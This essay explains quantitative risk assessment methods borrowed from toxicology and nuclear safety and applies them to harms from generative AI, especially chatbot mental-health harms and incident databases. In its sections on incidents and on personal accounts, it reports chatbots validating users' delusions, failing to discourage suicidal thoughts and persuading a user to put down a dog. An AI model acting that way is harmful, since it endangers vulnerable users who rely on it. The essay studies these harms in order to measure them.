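# Quantitative risk assessment methods for harms from generative AI

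## What quantitative risk assessment is and where its methods come from

Quantitative risk assessment estimates in numbers how likely a possible harm is, how severe it would be and how many people it would reach. Regulators use it to set limits on chemicals in food and water, and to judge the safety of nuclear reactors. Researchers and governments now want to use it for generative AI, which means AI systems trained on very large collections of examples to produce text, images, sound, video or computer code. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models already calls for developers to estimate such risks with "state of the art" methods. But as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, the code does not define those methods and experts have not agreed on what they are.

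Many of the candidate methods come from two older fields. Toxicologists and epidemiologists developed ways to estimate the harm a substance does to a population steadily exposed to it, while nuclear engineers developed ways to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. The methods look quite different, but one definition of risk covers both.

### Hazard, exposure, dose and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a toxic solvent, a reactor core, or an AI system's behaviour of confidently giving wrong medical advice. Exposure is contact with the hazard or its effects, and dose is a measured amount of exposure, such as micrograms of solvent swallowed per day or minutes per day spent with a chatbot. Risk consists of the possible harms from a hazard and the likelihood and severity of each.

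In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) use the example of the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk, which people treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner.

Their formal definition starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The analyst answers by writing a list of scenarios. Each line of the list holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole list:

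*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick thought the popular shorter formula, "risk is probability times consequence", was misleading because the multiplication discards most of the information in the list. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both come out as one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same situation. Kaplan and Garrick sorted the scenarios by severity and plotted a risk curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage. Two technologies with the same average loss can have very different risk curves.

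The obvious weakness is that no list is complete. Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" category for everything the analyst has not thought of, and estimated its probability from the years of experience in which no such event has occurred. This evidence is quite useful for a technology with a long and stable record, but has very little value for a system released last month.

### The four steps of the Red Book

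In the 1970s several US agencies were regulating the same chemicals and reaching wildly different risk estimates from the same underlying studies. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* traces the differences to the agencies' statistical assumptions and methods of extrapolation. Industry sued, public interest groups sued, and Congress asked for a review. The outcome was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which everyone calls the Red Book. Its committee divided the work into four steps:

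1. Hazard identification: deciding whether exposure to an agent can make a health condition more common.
2. Dose-response assessment: working out how the frequency of the condition changes with the dose.
3. Exposure assessment: measuring or estimating how much of the agent people meet, how often and for how long, and which people they are.
4. Risk characterisation: combining the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of how many people will fall ill, with a statement of the uncertainty.

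The decision about how much risk to accept lies outside all four, and the committee left it to regulators.

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. A solvent has leaked into the water supply of a city of 500,000 people. Experiments on rats have linked it to liver cancer, which settles the hazard identification for now. Water samples and surveys of drinking habits suggest that the average resident swallows 4 micrograms a day. Toxicologists estimate that each microgram per day, kept up for a lifetime, adds 5 in a million to a person's chance of getting the cancer. Risk characterisation is then a multiplication:

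4 micrograms a day × 0.000005 per microgram a day × 500,000 people = 10 cancers

Spread over a 70-year lifetime, that is about one extra case every seven years. Nobody could distinguish it from the liver cancers that half a million people would develop anyway, so the estimate can't be checked by counting patients. Its reliability depends on its inputs. Chemists can measure the 4 micrograms and a census gives the 500,000, but the 0.000005 is harder to establish.

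### Linear and threshold models

For most chemicals there are no useful human data, so the estimate of risk per microgram comes from tests on rats or mice. In the standard test as of 1983, experimenters gave one group of animals the highest dose they could tolerate, a second group half as much, and a third group none. They used high doses because weak effects do not show up in small groups. Even the largest study on record by then, with 24,000 animals, was designed only to find the dose that raised tumours by 1%. Regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. To estimate such risks, analysts have to extend the dose-response curve far below the lowest dose tested.

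Suppose that in the solvent experiment a dose equivalent to 10,000 micrograms a day in humans gave cancer to an extra 5% of the animals. The simplest way to estimate the risk at lower doses is to draw a straight line from that point to zero. This linear no-threshold model assumes that half the dose carries half the risk and that even the smallest dose carries some. Dividing 0.05 by 10,000 gives the 0.000005 used above. A second analyst might assume that risk rises with the square of the dose. A third might assume that the body copes completely with small amounts, so that doses below a threshold of, for instance, 100 micrograms a day do no harm. All three models can fit the same experimental result.

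| Model | Added lifetime risk at 4 micrograms a day | Extra cancers in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Linear no-threshold | 1 in 50,000 | 10 |
| Risk rises with the square of the dose | 8 in a billion | 0.004 |
| Threshold at 100 micrograms a day | 0 | 0 |

Even without the threshold model, the straight line and the squared curve give results that differ by a factor of 2,500. The half-dose group would not distinguish between them. At 5,000 micrograms, the straight line predicts tumours in 2.5% of the animals and the squared curve in 1.25%, a difference of less than one animal in a group of fifty.

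The same thing happens in real cases. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the Red Book's chapter on method, cites an attempt to find the dose of one nitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. A model that is almost linear at low doses gave an estimate of 0.03 parts per billion. Another standard model gave 2.7 parts per billion, about ninety times as high.

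The committee concluded that analysts could not choose between such models by how well they fit the data, and had to consider biology as well. If a chemical damages DNA directly, a threshold may be less likely than if it acts indirectly, though scientists disputed even that. The shape of the curve at low doses therefore depends on the mechanism, the chain of causes by which exposure produces harm. Apparent thresholds can also be misleading. The 24,000-animal study seemed to show one for bladder tumours, but it disappeared when analysts replotted the data on a finer scale. Even if every individual has a threshold, these thresholds differ, so the population may not have a single one.

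Risk assessors occasionally don't need to extrapolate. For ozone and carbon monoxide, there may be enough human data at the levels people breathe, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *The NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm*.

For harms other than cancer, regulators mostly don't estimate probabilities. The method in EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* typically starts from the highest dose at which researchers saw no adverse effect, or from a "benchmark dose" read off a fitted curve. Assessors then apply uncertainty factors for gaps in the data to get a reference dose, a daily amount that is probably safe over a lifetime. Dividing the actual exposure by the reference dose gives a "hazard quotient". A quotient above 1 is a reason for concern, but it is not a probability, so multiplying it by a population does not give a number of victims. Readers should check whether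 a "risk score" in any field is a probability or a ratio like this one.

The default model also has large practical consequences, so it attracts political attention. Radiation protection in the United States has been based on the linear no-threshold model since the 1950s, and in 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to drop it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to reconsider the model and to adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. The order cited no supporting evidence, according to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*

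### Fault trees and event trees

Reactor accidents pose a different problem, because counting them could not distinguish a dangerous technology from a safe one. By 1975, American commercial reactors of the common water-cooled types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a fuel meltdown. But even if the true rate were one meltdown per 200 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none over that period would be more than one in three.

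In *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Bartel (2016) describes early attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the weapons reactors at Hanford, proposed splitting a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. Eight months later, the company gave up on getting realistic figures. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The government did not rely on this estimate because the range was so wide and so optimistic.

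The first full-scale success was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took three years and about 70 person-years of work. His team had no data on meltdowns, but they had data on failures of pumps, pipes and valves, and on operators' mistakes. They used two kinds of diagram to estimate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of these smaller events. The method has been called probabilistic risk assessment ever since.

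A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. For example, a plant's emergency cooling might have a main electric pump and a separate backup line. Cooling fails if the electric pump does not start and the backup line delivers no water. The backup line delivers no water if its diesel pump does not start or someone has left its valve shut.

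```
Emergency cooling fails
└─ AND
   ├─ A: electric pump does not start (0.01)
   └─ OR: backup line delivers no water
      ├─ B: diesel pump does not start (0.02)
      └─ C: valve left shut (0.03)
```

If the three events are independent, the backup line fails with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 0.05. Multiplying this by the electric pump's failure probability of 0.01 gives about 0.0005, so emergency cooling fails about once every 2,000 times the plant needs it.

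An event tree works forwards from an initial failure, here a burst cooling pipe that occurs once in 1,000 years of operation. It branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. The fault tree gives the probability at the cooling branch. Suppose also that the containment building, the last barrier around the reactor, fails in one meltdown out of ten.

| What follows the burst pipe | Frequency per year | Consequence |
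|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | about 1 in 1,000 | Repairs, no melting |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | about 1 in 2.2 million | Melted core, little radioactivity outside |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | about 1 in 20 million | Large release of radioactivity |

Each row holds a scenario, a likelihood and a consequence, which is exactly the triplet of Kaplan and Garrick.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the pumps fail independently. If the same technician services both and makes the same mistake on each, both pumps fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If this happens once in 1,000 demands, the chance that emergency cooling fails roughly triples, from 0.0005 to about 0.0015, even though every figure in the original tree was correct.

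Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. To assess the consequences, they analyzed 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and nearby population, and estimated the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at about 1 in 3 million per plant per year. An expert panel under the physicist Hal Lewis reviewed the work in 1978. According to Bartel, the panel admired the method but found that the team had substantially understated its uncertainties and that the executive summary claimed too much. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

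Two months later, mechanical faults and human error caused a small loss of coolant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a reactor partly melted down. Rasmussen's team had singled out small losses of coolant as more important than people thought. Four decades later, Robert Budnitz, a reactor safety specialist who had sat on the Lewis panel, judged that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". This is one participant's judgment, but he had earlier been a critic of the study. I take from the episode that a list of scenarios can be sound and useful even when the error bars around the numbers are much too narrow.

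The team could also argue from physics that a large release required melted fuel, and that fuel can melt in only a limited number of ways, so their list was probably close to complete. Jackson and colleagues observe that a nearly complete list isn't possible for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can go wrong in ways that nobody specified beforehand. Researchers have nonetheless begun to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI.

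### Natural variation and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts often distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is natural variation. For example, residents of the same city drink different amounts of water, and the wind on the day of an accident may blow towards a town or out to sea. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the straight line or the threshold describes the solvent. Further research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can only describe natural variation more exactly.

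An average can hide the difference. Suppose that half the city drinks only bottled water and that the linear model is certainly right. The expected number of cancers is five, all among the people who drink tap water, and the city can prevent them by supplying those people with clean water. Now suppose instead that everyone drinks tap water, but toxicologists give even odds to the linear model and the threshold model. The average is again five, but the expected number is ten if the linear model is right and zero if the threshold model is right. A good experiment might show which model is right.

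Kaplan and Garrick handled this by distinguishing frequency from probability. Frequency is how often an outcome would occur if the same situation were repeated many times, like the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. Probability is a degree of confidence given the available evidence, so an analyst who does not know a frequency can still assign probabilities to its possible values. Doing this for a risk curve produces a family of curves instead of one, which lets the analyst make statements such as "we are 90% confident that accidents this bad happen less than once in 10,000 years". In these terms, the Lewis panel's complaint about the reactor study was that its curves were too close together.

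### Why a test of a model is not yet a measure of risk

Most numbers about AI systems come from AI benchmarks, standard tests that developers and outside researchers run on a model (unrelated to the benchmark dose in toxicology). A benchmark score shows what a model can do, or tends to do, under test conditions. In the Red Book's scheme, that is evidence for hazard identification, most similar to the quick laboratory test for whether a chemical causes mutations. Such laboratory tests are fast, cheap and good for screening, but they do not show how many cases of cancer a chemical will cause. The National Research Council's committee thought that, without animal data, they were rarely sufficient even to conclude that a chemical causes cancer.

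A model might answer 80% of the questions correctly on a test of practical virology. To estimate the risk of a deliberate epidemic from this score, an analyst also needs to know how many people want to cause one and can reach the model, how often it refuses them, how much its answers would help them with the laboratory work, and how many people an outbreak would reach. The analyst also needs a baseline, the level of harm to expect without the model, since some of those people might manage with textbooks. The score helps estimate only how much the model's answers would help. If one company offers the model to anybody with an internet connection and another restricts it to vetted laboratories, the risk differs even though the score is the same.

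Everyday harms need to be assessed in the same way. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1% of medical test questions may hurt many people or none, depending on whether its users always check with a doctor. Jackson and colleagues therefore ask for models of the whole path from an AI system to a harm, including the people and institutions involved. They also treat the whole system, including its tools and interface, as the thing to assess, because people seldom use the bare model that is tested.

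## Choosing the harm to assess and measuring it

A claim such as "chatbots damage mental health" is too vague to quantify. The analyst first has to specify the system, the population, the outcome that counts as damage, the period, and a comparison case without the system.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for most of this. Its questions take the form "Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?", where the opportunity is whatever brings the subjects into contact with the hazard. In the main example, the subjects are conversations between people in the United States and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe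 is a calendar year. Counting people or deaths instead of conversations would be equally valid but would give a very different answer.

The template is adapted from PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), which doctors use, but it omits the comparison. Mengesha and colleagues compare one year with the next, which suits their aim of spotting trends, and they acknowledge that a full analysis would have to subtract any harm that AI use prevents. An analyst who wants to know how much harm a system causes has to restore the comparison.

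A chatbot's harm can usually be compared against more than one baseline. A lonely teenager without a chatbot might talk to a friend, read a forum or lie awake alone. A government considering an age limit needs to know what teenagers would do if they lost access. A company about to release an update mostly needs to know whether the new version is worse than the current one.

The system also needs a precise definition, because products change while keeping their names. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports automated test results on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The previous version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and the October 2025 version did so in 92%. An estimate of harm from "ChatGPT in 2025" would average over both versions.

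### Matching the harm to a method

The methods borrowed from toxicology and nuclear safety suit different kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Example | Method | What the analyst has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated personal use | Growing dependence on a companion chatbot | Dose-response | Change in symptoms for each extra hour of use |
| Deliberate attack | AI-assisted theft from a bank | Sequence of events | Number of attempts, and the chance of success at each stage |
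| Everyday error | Wrong drug dose in an answer | Failure rate | Share of answers with the error, and how often people act on them |
| Diffuse social change | Falling trust in all video evidence | No good fit | Unclear |

Harm from repeated use of generative AI is most like harm from a solvent in a water supply, because some people are exposed more than others and researchers can compare them. Everyday errors happen often enough for researchers to count them. A serious attack is more like a reactor accident, which analysts have to break into stages because they have so few complete cases.

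Attacks are also hard to monitor because attackers do not declare what they are doing and most failed attempts go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their framework to cyberattacks and to scams using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people), they could not tell whether the harm per exposure was rising or falling. They did reach a classification for voice-cloning fraud, but only by dividing the harm by the whole population at risk, because they lacked the number of people fraudsters had actually targeted.

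Diffuse social change is the harm least suited to quantitative risk assessment. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses misinformation to illustrate three layers of evaluation. At the capability layer, researchers test whether a model produces false statements, and at the human interaction layer, they test whether those statements mislead readers. The systemic impact layer covers effects such as a loss of trust in shared media, which also depend on social norms and on whether a country has fact-checking institutions.

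Experiments can handle the first two layers. The third has no unexposed group, because people who never use a chatbot still live in the same media environment as everybody else. It also has no single accident to put at the top of a fault tree, and trust in the media changes for many reasons besides AI. Some harms belong to two rows of the table. A faked recording of a politician is a deliberate attack, and thousands of them might also make people doubt genuine recordings. Assessing each fake separately would miss that second effect.

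### Psychological scales, clinical events, money and rights

After choosing a harm, the analyst needs a unit to measure it. For mental health, the most sensitive unit is usually a psychological scale, which converts questionnaire answers into a score.

Suppose scores on a loneliness scale follow a bell curve with an average of 50, about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60, and psychologists call anyone above 70 severely lonely. In a population of one million, about 23,000 people would score above 70. If chatbots raised everybody's score by one point, hardly anyone would notice the change, but the number of severely lonely people would rise to about 29,000. A randomised trial would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point shift in the average. It would need about 11,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the shift by counting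 the severely lonely.

One point on a scale means little by itself, and most of the available data come from surveys rather than trials. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that dependent or compulsive chatbot use is associated with mental health symptoms. The chatbot use could cause the symptoms or result from them, and measuring the same people repeatedly would help to separate the two explanations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for tracking users over time because some drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first.

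Clinical events, such as hospital admissions, diagnoses and deaths, are easier to interpret. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found that 28 of the patients (0.013%) had a psychotic disorder and notes describing chatbot use that made it worse.

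Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark did a similar analysis of the records of nearly 54,000 patients, Fortune (2026) reported. They identified 38 patients, or about 0.07%, with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use, according to PsyPost. The Danish share is five times the American one, but much of the gap comes from the choice of outcome, because the Danish researchers counted every kind of psychological harm. Only 11 of the 38, or about 0.02% of all patients, had worsening delusions.

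Both teams could count only what clinicians had written down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that part of the rise in such notes probably reflects growing awareness among staff, and that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". If both are true, the notes are a poor guide to how common the harm is and how it is changing.

Money is the easiest unit to add up, but it is hard to tell which fraud losses AI caused. A bank knows how much a customer transferred, but it may not know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. Even a confirmed case may have replaced an older kind of fraud, since fraudsters impersonated relatives and company directors before voice cloning existed.

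Rights violations differ from other harms because the violation itself can be the whole harm. A fake sexual image wrongs the person in it even if she doesn't lose her job or fall ill. Discrimination is often impossible to detect from a single case. A rejected job applicant cannot tell whether the software was biased, and an investigator has to compare rejection rates between groups to find out.

*Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harms, which people can observe and verify, from intangible ones. It notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. Risk assessors can therefore be tempted to cover injuries and financial losses thoroughly and give intangible harms only a paragraph of prose.

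### Severity scales and the MIT tracker

A severity scale avoids the choice of unit by sorting every harm into a few levels, but very different events can end up on the same level. On one scale used in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, "moderate" could mean that somebody was injured, that somebody was nearly injured, or that an event materially affected civil liberties.

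The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes incidents from that database and rates each kind of harm separately. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories:

- physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss and environmental harm
- malicious content, unequal treatment, and harm to civil rights, democracy or privacy
- psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, which MIT added to ten categories based on CSET's

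Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, reads the reports of an incident and assigns the levels, as part of a system built by the company Arcola AI. According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is good enough for sorting some 1,600 incidents, which would take people a long time. But if a news article leaves out the number of victims, neither the model nor an expert can tell from it how many there were, even if their ratings agree closely.

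The scale's "negligible" rating includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a large number of negligible ratings does not mean that many people suffered slightly. The scale also covers only individual incidents, which excludes diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a copy of the data from June 2026, in which 567 of the 1,498 incidents fell under malicious actors and 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Because diffuse harms are excluded, these counts do not measure how important AI's effects on work and the environment are compared with its misuse.

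Severity levels are also ranks rather than amounts. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one system has caused two incidents at level 3, and another has caused one at level 1 and one at level 5. The average is 3 for both, but if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the second system has done about fifty times as much harm. Giudici and colleagues avoid averages for this reason and measure how concentrated the ratings are within each category. Ratings are most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. This may help a regulator decide where to look first, but it is not an estimate of how much harm anyone has suffered.

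### The 499 incidents and who was harmed

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed manual analysis of generative AI incidents. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers coded each incident for the type of output, the people affected, up to two harms, and every technical or human failure that contributed. They practised together on a tenth of the data, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

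Harm to autonomy was the most common of the 12 categories. Most cases of it that involved malicious use were impersonations, as when fraudsters used deepfakes of senior executives to cheat the executives' companies. Deepfakes also accounted for much of the political, psychological and financial harm, through false stories about politicians, sexual images made without consent, and scams. Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, contributed to 56, including several in which someone submitted the false information to a court.

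In most incidents, the victims had not used the system. In all but one case, harms to autonomy fell on people or organisations other than the user. By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the person harmed was usually the one interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. If they are right, a risk assessment that covers only a product's customers will miss most victims.

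Li and colleagues established who gets hurt in the incidents that people report, but the databases make this finding look stronger than it is. A user's gradual slide into isolation or dependence has no date or headline, so it is less likely to be reported than a deepfake of a celebrity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such cumulative harms may fall largely on users.

The coding rules also affect the totals. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the coders assumed the worst plausible case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The coders did not know whether this was the wrong decision for the dog, so they assumed it was. This is a reasonable way to list possible harms, but it means the tallies are not counts of confirmed harms.

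### Why incident counts are not rates

A risk estimate is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed. An incident database includes only some of the people harmed and doesn't show how many were exposed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rising incident count can mean that people report incidents more often, that they use AI more, or that each use has become more dangerous. For example, if reports double while use triples, the product may be getting safer.

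They tried three sources to count US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and the counts differed widely.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation: harms in individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 4 |
| AI Incident Database, harms as estimated by a language model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
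| Estimate from OpenAI's statistics and figures on chatbot use | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The jump in the middle row comes almost entirely from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters. It has little to do with events in the world. An entry can stand for one death or for a statistic about a large population. The OECD's monitor similarly lists the Danish research on 54,000 patients as a single item, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026).

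For the bottom row, the denominator is the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly fell from about 60% to about 33%, even though the number that went badly rose. Both percentages are doubtful because they come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary use. The downward trend is more believable because the same exaggeration affects both years. However, the estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

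Reporting bias is a larger problem because companies rarely report their own failures. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled three databases and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. They compared 1,901 of these with companies' filings to US financial regulators and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from journalists. The number of incidents also depends heavily on the choice of database, since 6,129 of the 9,001 came only from the OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically and defines an incident more broadly than the others. Li and colleagues had left it out for those reasons.

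News coverage also over-represents the worst outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) collected 71 articles about 36 cases of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 described a death by suicide, and only one cited police or medical documents. These are counts of articles rather than cases, so a death reported in five articles counts five times.

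### What 185 personal accounts can show

Asking affected people directly gives a different picture. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and friends.

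Pairs of clinicians read each of the 185 accounts and judged that 102 clearly described delusional beliefs. Of those 102, 50 also described a chatbot that validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and about a sixth mentioned the loss of a job. Four accounts (2%) described a suicide, compared with 57% of the classifiable news articles in the review by Chung and colleagues. Neither percentage measures the risk to a chatbot user, because newspapers rarely cover a lost job and people who have died cannot submit their own accounts.

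The accounts do show a recurring pattern of chatbots encouraging people's delusions, beyond one or two newspaper stories. The pattern is a reason to investigate, as doctors' reports of suspected side effects are for drug regulators. Researchers can also use the accounts to choose which outcomes to include in a proper study. A study that recorded only hospital admissions would miss most of the isolation and many of the broken relationships.

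But the 102 out of 185 cannot be used to estimate the share of users who become delusional. Everyone in the sample came forward because they believed a chatbot had done harm, and the millions of people who use chatbots without trouble had no reason to visit the website. The 50 out of 102 also does not show that validation causes delusions. To show that, researchers would need to know how often chatbots validate the odd beliefs of people who stay well.

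The figures are uncertain even within the sample. The clinicians agreed about the presence of delusions in 71% of accounts before a third rater settled the differences, which is only moderately better than chance. The form for relatives and friends included direct questions about whether the person had withdrawn from others and whether they had called the AI conscious or alive, so it probably produced more reports of both than an open question would have. Morrin and colleagues present the work as detecting an early warning signal and do not claim to estimate prevalence or causation.

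### OpenAI's estimates and the missing baseline

Unlike the support group, OpenAI has data on all its users. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be summed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) applies the first two percentages to 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

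OpenAI does not appear to have updated these figures for its users as a whole. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), the company released its first report on use by teenagers in October 2026. Bergson and colleagues still used the 2025 figures for comparison that month.

The first problem is detection. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 300 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 80% of them, or 240. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other users, it adds about 500 false alarms. It then flags 740 users in a million, or 0.074%, which is very close to OpenAI's published share, but two thirds of those users have no such signs. These error rates are invented, but the true number could easily be much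 smaller than 560,000 for the same reason. It could also be larger, since some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

The second problem would remain if the detector were perfect. The estimates give the prevalence of distress among users, meaning how many users are in distress. A risk assessor needs the attributable harm, which is the harm that would not have occurred without the exposure:

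attributable harm = harm among exposed people − harm expected among the same people without the exposure

The second term is the baseline, which is the number of cases that would have occurred without the chatbot. People had psychotic episodes and planned suicide before chatbots existed, so a product with 800 million users will have many such people among them even if it affects nobody. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% means that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the baseline is also 700, the number attributable to the chatbot is zero. If it is 500, the chatbot accounts for 200 cases, and if it is 900, the chatbot has prevented 200. The 0.07% figure is equally compatible with all three baselines.

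Rates in the general population are a poor substitute for the baseline. Surveys and hospitals identify psychosis by interviews and diagnoses, whereas OpenAI looked for signs in a week of messages. Chatbot users also differ from non-users in age, health and many other ways. Some people may use a chatbot heavily because they are manic or can't sleep, in which case the illness caused the exposure.

Counting people with symptoms also misses some of the harm a chatbot might do, because it can worsen symptoms that people already have. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases. If a chatbot makes an already psychotic man's delusions far worse, he counts once in OpenAI's figure, just as he would have without the chatbot. A comparison of prevalence would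 therefore put the harm to him at zero. To include it, the analyst has to measure severity or duration as well.

Percentages from different sources can be similar even when they measure different things. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. Their figure is the share of mental health patients whose notes, over more than three years, included a report that a chatbot had worsened a psychosis. OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish 0.07% matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence.

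OpenAI could use data it already holds to better estimate how much harm is attributable to its models. When it replaces one model with another, it could keep a random group of users on the old version for a few weeks and compare how many users in each group develop signs of a crisis, and how long the signs last. Keeping users on the old version would be ethically awkward if the company already believed it was more dangerous. The comparison would also measure only the old model's harm relative to the new one, not how the same people would have fared with no chatbot.

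## Measuring who is exposed and how much

In the solvent example, water samples and surveys of drinking habits were enough to estimate how much people swallowed. Exposure to generative AI is harder to measure. A person may talk to a chatbot, read an AI summary above some search results, or receive a message that a colleague wrote with AI. The chatbot company holds a detailed record of the conversation but rarely shares it, and the other two contacts may leave no record that a researcher could find.

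### Ambient and personal exposure

Epidemiologists who study air pollution distinguish ambient exposure, the concentration of pollutants in a city's air, from personal exposure, the amount a particular resident breathes in. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Personal exposure is direct, chosen use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure is contact through institutions, media or other people, whether or not the person uses AI. For example, someone who has never used ChatGPT may have an insurer that uses AI to judge claims, or a hospital that uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first.

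Ambient exposure is common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half did not use chatbots, but 60% read AI summaries in search results, so at least about a tenth of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults told Pew in December that they come across such summaries at least sometimes.

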